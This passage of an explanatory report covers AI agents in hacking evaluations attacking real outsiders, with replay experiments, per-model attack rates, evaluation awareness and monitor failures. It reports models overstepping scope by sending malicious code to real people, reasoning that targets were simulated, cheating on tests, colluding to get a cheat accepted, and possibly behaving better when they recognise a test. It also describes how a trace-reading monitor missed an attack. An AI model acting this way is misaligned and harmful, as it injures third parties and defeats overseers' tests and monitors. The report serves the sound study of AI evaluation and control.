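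AISI wrongly assumed that the model would leave outsiders alone without being told to. Cyber Daily quotes the testers' explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as intended and respect limits. The exercise also had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme attempts. On 21 July, a week before the discovery, AISI had reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, but it had not expected anything this severe.

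### Replaying one incident

The misbehaviour occurred in nine of 43 runs, so it was not a one-off, but that count doesn't establish what caused it or what would have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the most serious run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code.

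When an agent's run becomes too long for the model to read in full, the surrounding program replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers edited that summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second model made up the results of the first model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers first removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was an unrelated person outside the exercise's authorised targets, or that an attack would have real consequences.

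The team ran each of the ten models 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 2,250 runs. The models continued the attack in 42% of these runs, counting those in which a model only prepared a further attack. Models that did not continue usually left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place.

Telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not lower its attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, a perfect score on the Princeton team's measure of outcome consistency. If its true rate in this situation were below 89%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%.

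A direct order worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack and to undo what it had already done, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on an OpenAI model when they added one line to the user's message saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. They tested this in ten simulated exercises, chosen because those exercises had provoked the most misconduct in early testing.

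| Model and situation | Text the model saw | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, replayed incident | 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 |
| Mythos 5, replayed incident | 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten simulated exercises | Standard description of the scope | 26 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten simulated exercises | Standard description and the extra line | 4 of 49 |

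Neither instruction rules out an attack. With three attacks in 25 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The order might also have worked better in the user's message, where such instructions usually go, than in a summary of the model's own work. But an operator who has to choose between explaining why an action would be harmful and forbidding it should forbid it.

In Anthropic's experiments on its own incident, making it clearer that the environment was real also barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, but unambiguous evidence did make it stop. How much evidence is needed to stop a model therefore seems to depend on the incident, and neither investigation found a rule that would predict it.

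### What the models said when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models direct questions at the same point in the run. With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked when the researchers let it continue instead of asking.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

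The longer Mythos 5 had been attacking when it was asked, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, even in runs with all 16 clarifications. The tool results gave little support for this answer. A model that reviewed them classified them as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and as evidence for one in 1 run.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although real people have such files too. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the setting was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack could go ahead. They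 call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access and found no single root cause.

A developer therefore cannot find out what an agent will do by asking a copy of it what would be right. Reading the reasoning trace is not enough either, because only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads traces for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour.

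### A hundred new scenarios

To test whether the problem was specific to one incident, AISI had a language model write 100 different hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be reachable. Everything was again simulated. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not try.

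| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
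| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last row shows that one model's clean record can be weak evidence about later models. By the rule of three, GPT-5.5's rate on exercises like these would be below 0.6% if its 500 runs were independent, or below 3% if the five runs of each exercise always agreed. But GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to be impractical, and a more capable model may overcome the same obstacles. The rates for OpenAI's next two models in the table were 7% and 32%. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text the model could read before completing the planned number of turns.

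These percentages do not estimate how often models attack strangers in ordinary use, because the instructions for writing the exercises described the kinds of situation likely to provoke such attacks, and the usual safeguards were off.

Even the ranking of models depends on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions in its own evaluations, but in AISI's exercises Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. In Anthropic's replica of its own worst incident, a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs. In AISI's exercises, the same two models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two teams counted different actions, which may explain some of the gap, but it is still too large to treat either figure as a general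 rate for these models.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias a result in either direction. A model that notices its surroundings are simulated may attack because it infers that nobody can be hurt, so the test would overstate the danger. The test would understate the danger if a model behaved unusually well because it suspected that its conduct was being tested, as it may do.

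Suppose that a model recognises a test of its conduct in a share a of runs and always behaves well in those. In the other runs it misbehaves at its normal rate, r. The test then measures

Measured rate = (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it does not recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero, however often the model misbehaves when it thinks no one is checking. Running more tests would then tighten the rule-of-three bound only on how often the model misbehaves when it knows it is being tested.

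This makes the improvement in Anthropic's newer models hard to interpret. Only 2% of Mythos 5's reasoning traces on the 100 exercises mentioned the possibility of an alignment test. The newer models attacked far less, but their traces mentioned this possibility much more often. Better training may have made them safer, and Anthropic has some evidence that adding alignment exercises to training reduces biased reasoning. They may also have attacked less because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each explanation contributed to the decrease.

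Discarding the runs in which a model says it suspects a test would not solve the problem. In 2% of traces, Mythos 5 raised the idea unprompted that the exercise was an alignment test, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45% of the time that it was at least partly an alignment test. The question may have suggested the answer in some cases, but a trace that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

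GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be higher than it would be on real systems. AISI still counts those attacks as evidence of a problem, because they violated the model's instructions whether or not anyone could be hurt. The incidents support this position, because in July Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real.

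### Tests built from real usage

A test built from real user conversations is harder for a model to recognise. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method called production evaluations, in which it takes past conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's final answer and has the new model write its own. The company has since used a method called deployment simulation to forecast misaligned behaviour when its own staff use Codex, its coding agent.

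Models rarely suspect that real work is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for its internal traffic. If models recognised a replayed test that rarely, then by the formula above the measured rate would be within 1% of the true one. Keeping recognition that low is harder for agents than for chat. A past conversation contains everything the new model needs, but a new agent may issue a command that the old one never tried, and the tester then has to invent the result.

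Tests drawn from past usage also contain dangerous situations only as often as they have already occurred, which can be very rarely. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found its first three incidents, which comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. Yet when Anthropic rebuilt the critical situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Replaying ordinary usage estimates an average rate well, and the methods for forecasting rare outputs can extend it somewhat, but neither will reveal a situation that the sample leaves out.

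### Agents acting together

AISI's replays and simulated exercises tested one agent at a time. A misbehaviour rate measured this way is not an upper limit for the same agents working together, because one agent's discovery can change what the others do. After the agents in the Hugging Face incident found their cheat, they worked together for days to get it accepted.

A low rate of cheating per agent gives little protection if other agents can copy the one that cheats. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat, at least one would start about 70% of the time. To bound a group's behaviour, testers would have to treat the whole group as one trial, which makes each trial far more expensive. The agents that shared the message board were supposed to be working alone, so even a developer who never deploys teams of agents may need such tests.

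### Did testing fail?

The testers' own statements support the view that testing did not predict the misbehaviour. Anthropic says that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. In a statement quoted by The Record, AISI said that the conduct reached a severity "we did not anticipate", though it also partly blamed its own design and configuration choices. A METR investigator wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack came as a surprise.

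Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had given its agents open internet access and disabled the filters. This is a fair criticism of the setup, but it is too general to serve as a prediction. It would apply equally to every model tested that way, yet misbehaviour rates under those conditions ranged from 0% to 60% in AISI's simulated exercises.

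The better defence of testing is that it worked once the investigators knew which situation to recreate. A few hundred runs per model were then enough to measure the rate of misbehaviour, compare models and show that an order works better than an explanation. Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its checks before release, which should catch a future model with the same fault unless it recognises the test. Accident investigation improves aviation in the same way.

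However, it does not bound the next failure. Testers can estimate how often a model misbehaves in a situation they have thought of, but they have no comparable way to estimate how many dangerous situations they have missed. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

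A working barrier between the agents and the internet would have prevented the damage without anyone having to predict the models' behaviour. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But such a barrier has to be checked like any other part of a system. Anthropic thought its agents were offline, and OpenAI had put its agents in separate sandboxes.
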